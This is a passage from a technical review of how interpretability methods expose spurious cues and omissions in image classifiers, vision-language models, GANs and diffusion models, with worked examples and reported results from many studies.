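1. Compute an LRP map for every photograph of a class and shrink the maps to the same small size. The study used 20×20 values, and sizes from 5×5 to 50×50 gave similar results.
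2. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to the few maps that are most like it. A table W records the links, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 for any other.
3. Compute the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W, where D lists each map's number of links along the diagonal.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of L, sort them from smallest to largest, and look for the first large gap. The number of eigenvalues before the gap is the number of groups.

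An eigenvector of L is a list of numbers, one per map, that L multiplies by a single factor, and this factor is the eigenvalue. Suppose that a group of maps has no links to any map outside it. If every map in the group gets a 1 and every other map a 0, multiplying by L gives only zeros, so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Each separate group adds one such zero. With four maps that form two linked pairs, the Laplacian is:

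```
         map 1  map 2  map 3  map 4
map 1      1     -1      0      0
map 2     -1      1      0      0
map 3      0      0      1     -1
map 4      0      0     -1      1
```

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. Real groups are rarely this separate. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between maps 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second eigenvalue, from 0.10 to 2, still indicates two groups.

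The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse maps showed clear gaps after the third and fourth. The maps formed four groups, corresponding to four ways the model recognised a horse photograph: by the horse and rider, by the tag in upright pictures, by the tag in wide pictures, and by hurdles and other riding equipment. The network's maps formed a single group, and so did the photographs. Grouping the photographs by appearance would not have exposed the tag, because it covers so few pixels.

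The photographs with hurdles show why it helps to sort maps as well as count errors. Both models found horses more reliably in these photographs, which suggests that both used hurdles as a cue. But the network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. The horses are often in mid-jump and facing the camera, so the network may simply have recognised that pose well. Editing out the hurdles would test directly whether they were a cue.

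### Image borders as a cue for aeroplanes

The network also had a fault, which the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes by hand. In the SpRAy results for aeroplanes, there were unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues, and one small group of maps was brightest along the top and bottom edges of the image.

The cause was the preprocessing. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had shrunk each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels. This padding becomes part of the input image, unlike the padding that convolutional layers add to their feature maps. In a wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight, the repeated pixels form smooth bands of sky at the top and bottom.

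To test whether the network used these bands, Lapuschkin and colleagues prepared the aeroplane photographs in five other ways, including with mirrored image content, random noise, random plain colours and plain sky blue. The average aeroplane score fell each time, and fell most with random noise, but noise might disturb a network for many reasons. Comparing the plain colours is more informative. The score fell much less with sky blue than with random colours.

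They then padded photographs that contained no aeroplane. Plain bands of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, with more effect at the top and bottom than at the sides. This would be expected if the network had learned the cue from aeroplane photographs, which usually have sky above and below the aeroplane.

The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, but it might produce false alarms when a camera is pointed at an empty sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues left the correction to a future version of the network, so they did not measure how much it would help.

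### Text and markers in chest X-rays

The same kind of error is dangerous in medicine, as with the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks for detecting the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks looked accurate but failed in new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists some of the cues the networks had used: markers for the left or right side of the body, annotations and image borders.

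DeGrave and colleagues blame the way researchers collected the data. If positive and negative images come from different places, any difference between the places predicts the diagnosis. They also warn that good results on data from elsewhere do not prove that a network uses signs of disease, since a shortcut may work there too.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues recreated this situation in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). They used PubMedCLIP, a foundation model (a general model that others adapt to particular tasks) for medical images. They combined 2,597 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative, with 535 from a mixed collection on GitHub, of which 342 were positive. They then trained a small classifier on PubMedCLIP's activations.

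The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative test images, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, which is easy for a model that can identify an image's source. On the GitHub images, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases. These images came from many sources, as they would in real use, so the lower figure better indicates how the classifier would perform.

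Kauffmann and colleagues checked whether the fault lay in PubMedCLIP. The model has no class score for LRP to divide, so they used an extension called BiLRP, which divides the similarity between two images. This similarity is the sum of the products of the two images' activations, and BiLRP traces each product back to both images to score pairs of patches. In pairs of positive X-rays, the similarity came largely from text that appeared in both. Reliance on text would help explain the false alarms, because it makes the positive and negative GitHub images hard to tell apart.

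BiLRP gave a similar result for CLIP, a foundation model trained to match images with captions. CLIP rated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. The researchers tested this by adding a logo to every picture in a set of eight truck classes, which lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier from 85.0% to 80.5%. The same change lowered the accuracy of an ordinary classifier by only 0.6 percentage points, so the larger drop was not simply due to the logo covering part of the picture. The researchers then removed the early-layer feature maps that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy rose to 85.0% with the logos and was 85.2% on the original pictures.

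They also examined a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compared each product image with images of intact products. Attribution maps, split by fineness of detail, showed that it relied heavily on very fine patterns in irrelevant parts of the background, which no person would notice in a photograph. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which suppresses aliasing, those patterns disappeared and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring the input solved most of the problem and brought the F1 score to 0.93.

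### Methods for removing a cue

Bach and colleagues recommended choosing another model or adding data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. For X-rays, an alternative is to remove everything outside the lungs before classification, as Bassi and Attux did in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. Their system's LRP maps agreed with the areas that radiologists considered important, but the experiments still revealed a bias from the choice of databases.

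Several newer methods correct a model that has already learned a cue. P-ClArC first finds a direction v in activation space that separates images with the cue from images without it. It then replaces each image's component along v with the average for images without the cue. If v is the first of two coordinates and this average is 1, activations of (5, 2) become (1, 2). This also removes useful information along v. RR-ClArC instead trains the model further and penalises it when its output changes as activations move along v. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set in which every combination of class and cue is equally common.

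Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, proposed counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). A program edits each training image just enough to change the classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier should recognise smiles, but in its training data smiling faces usually have a bolder copyright tag. The program may change the answer for a serious face to "smiling" just by making the tag bolder. A teacher, who can be a person or another model, labels the edited picture "not smiling" because the face is still serious. The classifier then trains again with this picture added to its training data.

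They compared the methods on this task and on tissue images in which the hospital's staining and scanner gave a clue to whether cancer was present. Each model learned from 1,000 images in which the cue was very strongly linked to the label. The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue. A classifier that used only the cue would get two combinations entirely right and two entirely wrong, for an average of 50%.

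| Correction | Smiles, with tag as cue | Cancer, with hospital as cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| DFR | 53.0% | 71.9% |
| P-ClArC | 65.9% | 72.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7% | 81.3% |
| CFKD | 79.6% | 78.7% |

Both uncorrected models relied almost entirely on the cue. Every method helped, though DFR barely helped with smiles, and even the best corrected models misclassified about one image in five. The methods also had information that engineers often lack. DFR and the two ClArC methods received perfect labels showing which images contained the cue. CFKD did not need these labels, but its teacher in most experiments was a model trained on data without the artificial bias, and anyone who had such a model could use it directly. In a smaller experiment with synthetic images, human teachers also improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random ruined it.

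Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, examined what happens when SpRAy must supply the missing labels. In most of their datasets, the rarest combinations of class and cue had only 8 of the 800 training images. SpRAy performed poorly on such small groups and on cues that involve many features at once, such as a person's gender in a test of hair colour. Explanation-based corrections still generally outperformed other corrections, and CFKD was the most consistent, although Bender co-invented it. The validation sets had only two images of each rare combination, too few to choose reliably between settings or corrected models.

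*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (October 2026) removes the cue from the data without changing the model's internals. It describes images with a dictionary of visual elements and removes the elements that explanations identify as spurious. In tests with three kinds of artifact, the resulting models came close to one trained on clean data. When the artifact was a signature, accuracy was highest after removing 1.0% of the dictionary elements, compared with 5.7% of the pixels when LRP guided the removal.

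## Background cues in ImageNet classes

An attribution map explains a classifier's score for a single photograph, so researchers had to compute and sort many maps to learn how one classifier recognised horses. Activation maximization instead generates an image of what raises a class's score in general, without using photographs. Researchers have used this method and others built on it to find hundreds of background cues in ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

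### Drawing a picture of a class

In activation maximization, a program starts from a random-noise image X and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise a(X), the activation of a unit or the score of a class. Without a constraint, this procedure, called gradient ascent, usually ends in something like static, because a huge number of images score highly and few of them resemble photographs. The program therefore subtracts a penalty r(X) for unnatural images, with λ setting its strength:

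X* = argmax [a(X) − λ r(X)]

A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose λ is 1 and two rows of six pixels get the following scores:

```
pixels         score a    penalty r    a − r
0 1 0 1 0 1       9           5          4
0 0 0 1 1 1       7           1          6
```

The flickering row has the higher score before the program subtracts the penalty, but the smooth row scores higher afterward. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. The penalty also limits what the picture can show. For example, it would tend to erase the very fine background patterns that the defect detector in the previous section relied on.

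Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka drew several classes this way in *Inceptionism* (2015). Their pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached, and they suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They didn't report how many training photographs included arms, or any test on dumbbells lying on the floor. The program adds anything that raises the score, even slightly, so the pictures suggest that the network treated arms as evidence for a dumbbell, but it might still recognize a dumbbell without them.

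In the doctoral thesis *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) found similar cues in Inception-V3, a widely used ImageNet classifier. The pictures for "hammer", "nail" and "screw" contained fingers, hands or arms. The picture for "plate" contained forks, knives and glasses, and those for "llama" and "zebra" contained fences like those in zoos. Carloni cautions that such pictures can't prove what a unit has learned. Recognising a shortcut in them also takes familiarity with the subject. A fence is easy to recognise as background, but the method did not give useful insight into classifiers of medical images.

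### Marking features as core or spurious

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) searched for such cues systematically by examining each of the 2,048 features that a ResNet-50 computes just before its class scores. They used an adversarially robust network, which is trained to classify images correctly even after small changes chosen to increase its error as much as possible. Altering an image to raise a feature's activation in such a network tends to produce changes people can see and interpret, whereas in an ordinary network it often adds only noise.

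They ranked the features for each class by importance, which is a feature's average activation on the images the network assigned to that class, multiplied by the feature's weight in the class score. For example, a feature with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 has an importance of 0.6. They kept the five most important features and prepared three displays for each: the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to amplify it. The displays complement each other. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but the amplified image showed that the feature responded to the wires.

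Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then judged each feature. They said whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and they gave reasons and rated their confidence. A feature counted as core if most of them chose the main object, and as spurious otherwise.

The first study covered 232 classes, chosen largely because several networks did especially well or badly on them. The workers marked 160 of the 1,160 features (14%) as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common at the fourth and fifth ranks than at the first three, so looking beyond the top five would probably have revealed more.

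To check whether ordinary networks used these cues, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the heatmaps marked. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of their photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. They found similar trends when they made the total amount of noise similar across regions, which matters because water may cover more of the picture than a head does.

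Drakes were an extreme case, but across all classes, four standard networks still lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones. A network that relied on the objects themselves should lose much more from noise on core regions.

### Ranking photographs by their cues

Noise makes a photograph unnatural, which can affect a network for reasons unrelated to the cue. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, avoided this by comparing unaltered photographs. They first extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes, which gave 630 spurious features among 5,000, spread over 357 classes. They then gave each photograph x in a class a spuriosity score, which measures how strongly the class's spurious cues are present:

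spuriosity(x) = average over spurious features i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. If a water feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over otter photographs, a river photograph with an activation of 3 scores 2, and a land photograph with an activation of 1 scores −2.

Wang and colleagues tested 89 networks on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs of each class. Every network did worse on the low-ranked ones, generally by 10 to 30 percentage points. The networks tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs. The gap varied about three times as much between classes as between networks. The researchers concluded that the training data matters far more than the design or training method. CLIP, which was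 trained on other data, did better on photographs without the cues than expected from its accuracy on the rest.

Photographs without the usual background may also be difficult for other reasons, such as an animal's unusual pose, so the cue may not explain the entire gap. The researchers used the ranking to reduce the gap by retraining only the last layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs from each of the 357 classes. The gap fell by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on the same number of randomly chosen photographs did not close the gap.

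In 15.7% of the classes, the networks did worse when the cue was present. In "car wheel", the most striking example, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked photographs. These show most of a car, which is strong evidence for one of ImageNet's car classes. In the five classes with the most extreme reversals, 80% of the highest-ranked photographs contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked. ImageNet allows only one label per photograph, so the ranking had also exposed a fault in the labels.

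### Giving each class fewer features

Examining five features per class is useful only if they account for much of the score. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, found that in an ordinary network they may not. They kept a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its last layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero. To obtain the weights β, they minimised

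prediction error + λ [½(1 − α)‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁]

The middle term discourages large weights. The last term, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes the less useful weights to exactly zero, and α sets the balance between the two terms. A class could then depend on about 20 features instead of 2,048. The table shows ImageNet accuracy with all the features, only the ten largest weights for each class, and only the remaining weights.

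| Last layer | All features | Ten largest weights | Remaining weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

An adversarially robust ResNet-50 with its original last layer reached only 29.0% accuracy using the ten largest weights, compared with 61.2% using all of them. Singla and Feizi ranked features by average contribution, not just by weight, so the figure doesn't transfer exactly, but it suggests that five features can leave out much of what their network used.

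People also understood the sparse layer better. Annotators saw five features of an unnamed class and guessed which of three photographs the network would score highest for it. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original layer, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The sparse layer also made cues easier to test. When Wong and colleagues edited a chain-link fence into photographs of other things, the sparse network classified the photographs as "ballplayer". Adding water made it classify them as "snorkel". The original network made the same mistakes only in some cases, so a cue found in the sparse version needs checking there too.

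They used the same method to check a text classifier that other researchers had retrained to stop treating the names of religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity. They found from the sparse version that the classifier now treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the answer to "non-toxic" in 74.4% of cases with the sparse last layer and 62.2% with the original one.

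### Cues that trigger a class by themselves

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard, calling a cue harmful if it was enough to make a network predict the class when the object was absent. Their main example is a bird feeder that networks classify as "hummingbird".

A bird feeder is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, so features chosen by their average importance can miss it. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for the combinations of features that vary most among photographs of the same class. They multiplied each of the 2,048 activations by its weight for the class, then applied principal component analysis. One component responded to feeders. Singla and Feizi's method, limited to its top five features, found several similar views of hummingbirds but no feeder.

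For each component, a program started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximise the component's contribution to the class score. If, for example, the resulting image showed a feeder without a bird and the network still confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the cue was probably harmful. A researcher inspected ten components per class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person then checked the findings, which left 322 cues in 233 classes.

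The researchers then collected real photographs that contained a cue but not the object. Several networks classified feeders as hummingbirds even when there were bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers used such photographs to build a test called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. It measures the probability that a network gives a higher class score to a photograph of the object than to a photograph with only the cue. A perfect network would get 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

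ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version that has a "bird feeder" class, which supports the view that training data matters. But scores ranged from 0.630 to 0.882 among networks trained only on the standard ImageNet, so training data can't explain all the differences. Part of that range may come from how the researchers built the test. They kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks misclassified it, which puts those networks and similar ones at a disadvantage.

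The repair method SpuFix subtracts a harmful component's contribution to a score whenever that contribution is positive. If a score of 8 includes 3 from the feeder component, the corrected score is 5. SpuFix raised the robust network's result from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Stronger networks improved by at most about 0.025.

### When a background is good evidence

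In all of these studies, people decided which cues were spurious, and their decisions depended on the class. For example, Wang and colleagues show a feature that responds to flowers and is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly".

A pattern outside the object can still be useful evidence, and people rely on context too. After standard cropping, some test photographs labelled "balance beam" or "puck" don't show the object at all, so a network can only get the right answer from the surroundings. Neuhaus and colleagues report that part of the drop in accuracy from SpuFix came from such photographs, and they regard that part as an improvement.

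Whether a cue misleads depends on where someone uses the model. In a program that sorts holiday photographs, a feeder is evidence of a hummingbird, because people often photograph hummingbirds at feeders. With a camera pointed at a feeder, the feeder is in every frame, so it isn't evidence that a bird is there. The workers who marked features as part of the object or not didn't know how anyone would use the network, so their labels can't be used to determine whether a cue will mislead.

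The stricter standard avoids some of the disagreement, since an empty feeder is not a hummingbird in either setting. But it would miss a weaker cue. For example, a network may need to see water to recognise a drake, even if water alone doesn't make it answer "drake".

### The same cues in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from far more varied data than ImageNet. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models still depend on background cues. For each object, GPT-4 proposed things that often appear nearby, and a detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each one. The researchers then asked the models whether the object appeared in each of the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked photographs. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, including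 results for Qwen3.5, a model released in 2026.

| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

Qwen3.5 reported absent objects about ten times as often when the cue was present. The figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported only the most influential of up to 32 proposed cues for each class. The gaps were still larger than those from a random baseline. The models are small, so the results don't show how often the largest current models make these errors.

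Warning a model about the cue did not solve the problem. When the prompt named the strongest cue, an older Qwen model's false reports fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but its recognition of objects that appeared without their cue also fell, from 91.9% to 88.9%. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of an image encoder, the part of such a model that processes the picture, showed a gap of about 6 points, so the bias is already present before the language model processes the image.

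*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) found less obvious cues with a method derived from activation maximization. A program adjusts the input to an image generator until a vision-language model answers that the picture contains, for example, a leopard, while a separate detector finds none. The generator keeps the picture realistic, as the penalty does in the older method. The program then searches billions of web images for similar real pictures and keeps those that also mislead the model. This produced 11,756 groups of misleading images for 380 objects and three models. A simpler version, which ran the same search with text queries written by a language model, produced 7,525 groups. These tended to be easy to explain, such as mountainsides for ptarmigans, which live there. The image generator also led to unexpected groups, such as beads for leopards. People checked a sample from the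 image-generator version for one model and found that 5.2% of the images did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) also uses an image generator, but to examine ordinary classifiers. It adjusts the words of a prompt until the generated image strongly activates a class, so it produces a description as well as a picture. But a generator has its own associations, and might draw a hand around a hammer even if the classifier can recognize the hammer without one. Searching for real photographs, as Augustin and colleagues did, helps to rule this out.

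*SPELUNKA* (2026) instead starts from unlabelled images. Using no labels for birds or backgrounds, it recovered the known link between them in Waterbirds, a standard benchmark where water birds usually appear over water in the training images.

Retraining can reduce these errors. Augustin and colleagues trained one model on a mix of the misleading images they had found, for which the correct answer was "no", and photographs that did contain the objects. Its accuracy on a separate set of such cases rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, while its scores for captioning and answering other questions about images fell slightly. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect. The original model reported absent objects in 56% to 65% of images that contained only the background or another cue, and the retrained versions did so in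 12% to 23%. The paper notes that context sometimes helps a model recognise an object, so fewer false reports are an improvement only if the model still finds the objects that are present.

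## What image generators leave out

A classifier that mistakes an empty feeder for a hummingbird has learned a cue it should not use. An image generator can have the opposite fault and never learn to draw something in its training images. Such omissions are easy to miss because a picture of a church looks complete without people in front of it.

In 2019, many of the best image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. The generator may fool the discriminator with good images of only part of what the training set contains, a failure called mode collapse. Because a GAN's output shows only what it can draw, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) introduced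 two ways to find what it leaves out.

### Comparing the area of each object

The first method compares 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. A segmentation network labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes, and a program adds up the area of each class. If curtains cover less area in generated bedrooms than in real ones, the generator draws too few curtains or draws them too small.

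Bau and colleagues combined these differences into one number, the Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD):

FSD = ‖μg − μt‖² + Tr(Σg + Σt − 2(ΣgΣt)^½)

Here μg and μt list the mean area of each class in the generated and training images. The tables Σg and Σt record how much the areas vary and which classes vary together, and Tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. If the classes vary independently, the second term is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations. Suppose church images contain three classes, with areas in percent of the image:

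```
                        building   tree   person   sum
mean, real                 40       10       3
mean, generated            41       12       1
squared difference          1        4       4       9

std. deviation, real       15        8       5
std. deviation, generated  15        9       2
squared difference          0        1       9      10
```

The FSD is 9 + 10 = 19. People account for 13 of this, although they cover only 3% of the average real image.

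The table shows the results for three generators trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs.

| Generator | FSD | Objects with too little area |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | Beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | People, cushions, carpets, lamps, several types of furniture |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | Doors, wardrobes, people |

The FSD between two random samples of the real photographs was 5.57, so sampling noise can't explain these results. In other scenes, Progressive GAN underrepresented people, cars and fences around churches, chairs and stove exhausts in kitchens, and coffee tables and ottomans in living rooms.

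The generators differ in both design and training, so the scores don't show which difference mattered. Rarity alone can't explain the omissions, because people are more common than fountains in the church photographs yet were among the objects the generator left out.

### Reconstructing a photograph

A low area could also mean that the generator draws people so badly that the segmentation network doesn't recognise them. To check, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the neglected objects and looked for the closest image that Progressive GAN could produce.

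The simplest search adjusts the generator's input numbers until its output resembles the photograph. In a network with 15 layers, this search gets stuck on poor matches, even when the generator made the target image. If a person in the photograph is missing from the result, the cause may therefore be the search rather than the generator.

The researchers therefore searched for activations partway through the generator and used only the later layers to produce the image. Every generated image passes through these layers, so if they can't produce a picture from any activations, the whole generator can't produce it. The search has three steps:

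1. Train a small network to reverse each layer, then join these networks and fine-tune them together. The result estimates which input numbers would produce a given photograph x.
2. Run the estimate through the generator's early layers to get starting activations.
3. Add small corrections δᵢ to the activations of the early layers and adjust them to minimise ℓ(x, x′) + λ Σ‖δᵢ‖², where x′ is the reconstruction.

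The term ℓ measures how much the photograph and reconstruction differ, both in their pixels and in the features an image classifier computes from them. The second term keeps the activations close to those the early layers normally produce.

To check whether the search itself was failing, Bau and colleagues tested it on 100 images made by the generator, which the generator can reproduce exactly. The search reconstructed them with an accuracy above 99%. A large difference between a photograph and its reconstruction is therefore more likely to come from the generator than from the search. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the reversing networks were trained on generated images and may provide a worse starting point for photographs.

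The researchers showed each photograph next to its reconstruction. In one reconstruction, a large human figure was missing but the church remained, and in another, the parallel lines of a fence were missing. The generator drew each scene as if the missing object weren't there, rather than drawing a distorted version of it. When the researchers gave the bedroom generator a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the reconstruction resembled a bed with a white sheet.

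The method can't show that a generator can draw a given object. The later layers can produce images that the whole generator can't, so even an object that appears in a reconstruction may never appear in normal use. Bau and colleagues did not retrain a generator to test possible causes, and they did not determine why it leaves out some common objects.

### The droplets in StyleGAN

Most StyleGAN images also contained a blob resembling a water droplet, a fault that researchers traced to the generator's architecture. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found that even when the droplet was hard to see in the image, it was visible in the generator's feature maps. It appeared at a resolution of about 64×64 and grew stronger in later layers.

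The researchers suspected the normalization step. StyleGAN controls an image by multiplying each feature map by a factor called a style, which can make some maps ten or more times stronger. To keep this from disrupting later layers, the generator subtracts each map's mean and divides the map by its standard deviation. This normalization also erases any information in the relative strength of the maps.

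The generator can get around this with a spike, whose height sets the strength of the rest of the map after normalization. Suppose half of the 4,096 values in a 64×64 map are 1 and half are −1. Normalization leaves this map unchanged, and it turns a map with values of 10 and −10 into the same map. But changing one value in the first map to 640 raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 10, so normalization shrinks the other values to roughly 0.1 and −0.1.

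Removing the normalization made the droplets disappear completely, as expected under this explanation. The roughly 0.1% of images without a droplet were severely corrupted, which also supports it. In one, no droplet formed at 128×128, the facial features became too strong, and several false droplets followed at higher resolutions. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) also attributed the artifacts to an architecture that promotes very large activations.

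Simply removing the normalization would have sacrificed some control over the images. In the redesigned network, StyleGAN2, Karras and colleagues instead rescaled the weights of each filter:

w″ = w′ / √(Σw′² + ε)

Here w′ is a weight after multiplication by its style, the sum covers all the weights that feed one output map, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Scaled weights of 6 and 8 become 0.6 and 0.8. If every style doubles, the scaled weights are 12 and 16, but they still become 0.6 and 0.8. The calculation uses only weights, so a spike in the activations can't affect it.

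The droplets that the feature maps had exposed in nearly every image disappeared, but the standard quality score for faces barely changed. This score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), applies the FSD formula to a classifier's features instead of object areas, and lower scores are better. It fell from 4.40 to 4.39 for faces and from 3.27 to 3.04 for cars.

Abnormally large activations also occur in newer generators. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) maps them and suggests they are a symptom of corrupted information about individual patches.

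### Missing and incomplete objects in diffusion models

Most current research on image generators concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared real and generated images much as Bau and colleagues had, but without a fixed list of objects. They gave the captions of 10,000 real images to four diffusion models. A vision network processed the real and generated images, and an SAE split its activations into 32,000 features. For each feature k, they computed

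δ(k) = σ(mean activation in generated images − mean activation in real images)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and they treated values below 0.1 as omissions. Bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents were among the features that models suppressed. All four models failed to reproduce the white space, while only one, Kandinsky, left out pans.

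Features that were rare in the real images tended to show larger discrepancies, which suggests that the data is the cause. But averages for rare features are less reliable, and the researchers did not test this explanation by retraining a model with more examples. *Towards Generating Realistic 3D Semantic Training Data for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a similar pattern in generated driving scenes, where rare classes such as trucks, poles and traffic signs were generated least well.

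The cause of incomplete objects is better established. In *Penalizing Boundary Activation for Object Completeness in Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for images of 1,200 kinds of object and found that 45.7% showed only part of the object. Asking for "a complete" object lowered this only to 43.2%. The original data was an unlikely cause, because only 4% of a sample of the training images had incomplete objects.

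The researchers suspected that the incomplete objects came from random cropping, a preprocessing step that cuts each training image differently to add variety. To test this, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 images with and without cropping. Incomplete objects became more common with cropping and less common without it, even for kinds of object that were not in the fine-tuning images, so the fault comes largely from training. Retraining the whole model would take a lot of computation, so the researchers used attention maps to discourage the model from placing objects near the border during the first 5 of 50 generation steps. This reduced the share of incomplete objects to 17.3%.

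Models also omit objects that the prompt names. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, looked for the moment when this happens. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise ε in the current image xₜ. Removing all of it at once gives a preview of the final image:

preview = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε) / √ᾱₜ

where ᾱₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when the image is noisier. For a prompt requesting a dog and a cat on a sofa, a cat's face appeared in an intermediate preview, but the final image contained only the dog. The model had therefore begun to draw the cat and then lost it.

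In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) found signs of such omissions in the activations for the prompt's words. They studied FLUX.1-Dev, a transformer that processes text tokens and image patches together. Simple classifiers used the attention keys of an object's token to predict whether the object would be missing, with up to 91.0% accuracy. In one example, the predicted probability that a book was present began to rise at the fourth step, just as the book became visible in the preview.

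The researchers then averaged the keys separately for missing and present objects, and shifted the keys in the direction of "missing" during generation. This made the model more likely to draw the object, raising its score from 0.81 to 0.92 on prompts with two objects and from 0.18 to 0.40 on prompts with six. The intervention shows that these activations affect what the model draws, but it doesn't explain why the model omits objects.

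Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained small diffusion models on computer-made scenes of spheres and cubes to study the role of data. When training data was scarce, adding objects to the scenes hurt performance more than making some colours, positions or counts rarer. They also withheld some combinations from training, such as a particular colour with a particular number of spheres. The more combinations they withheld, the worse the models became at producing them, even though every colour and number still appeared in the training data.

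### Faster models with less variety

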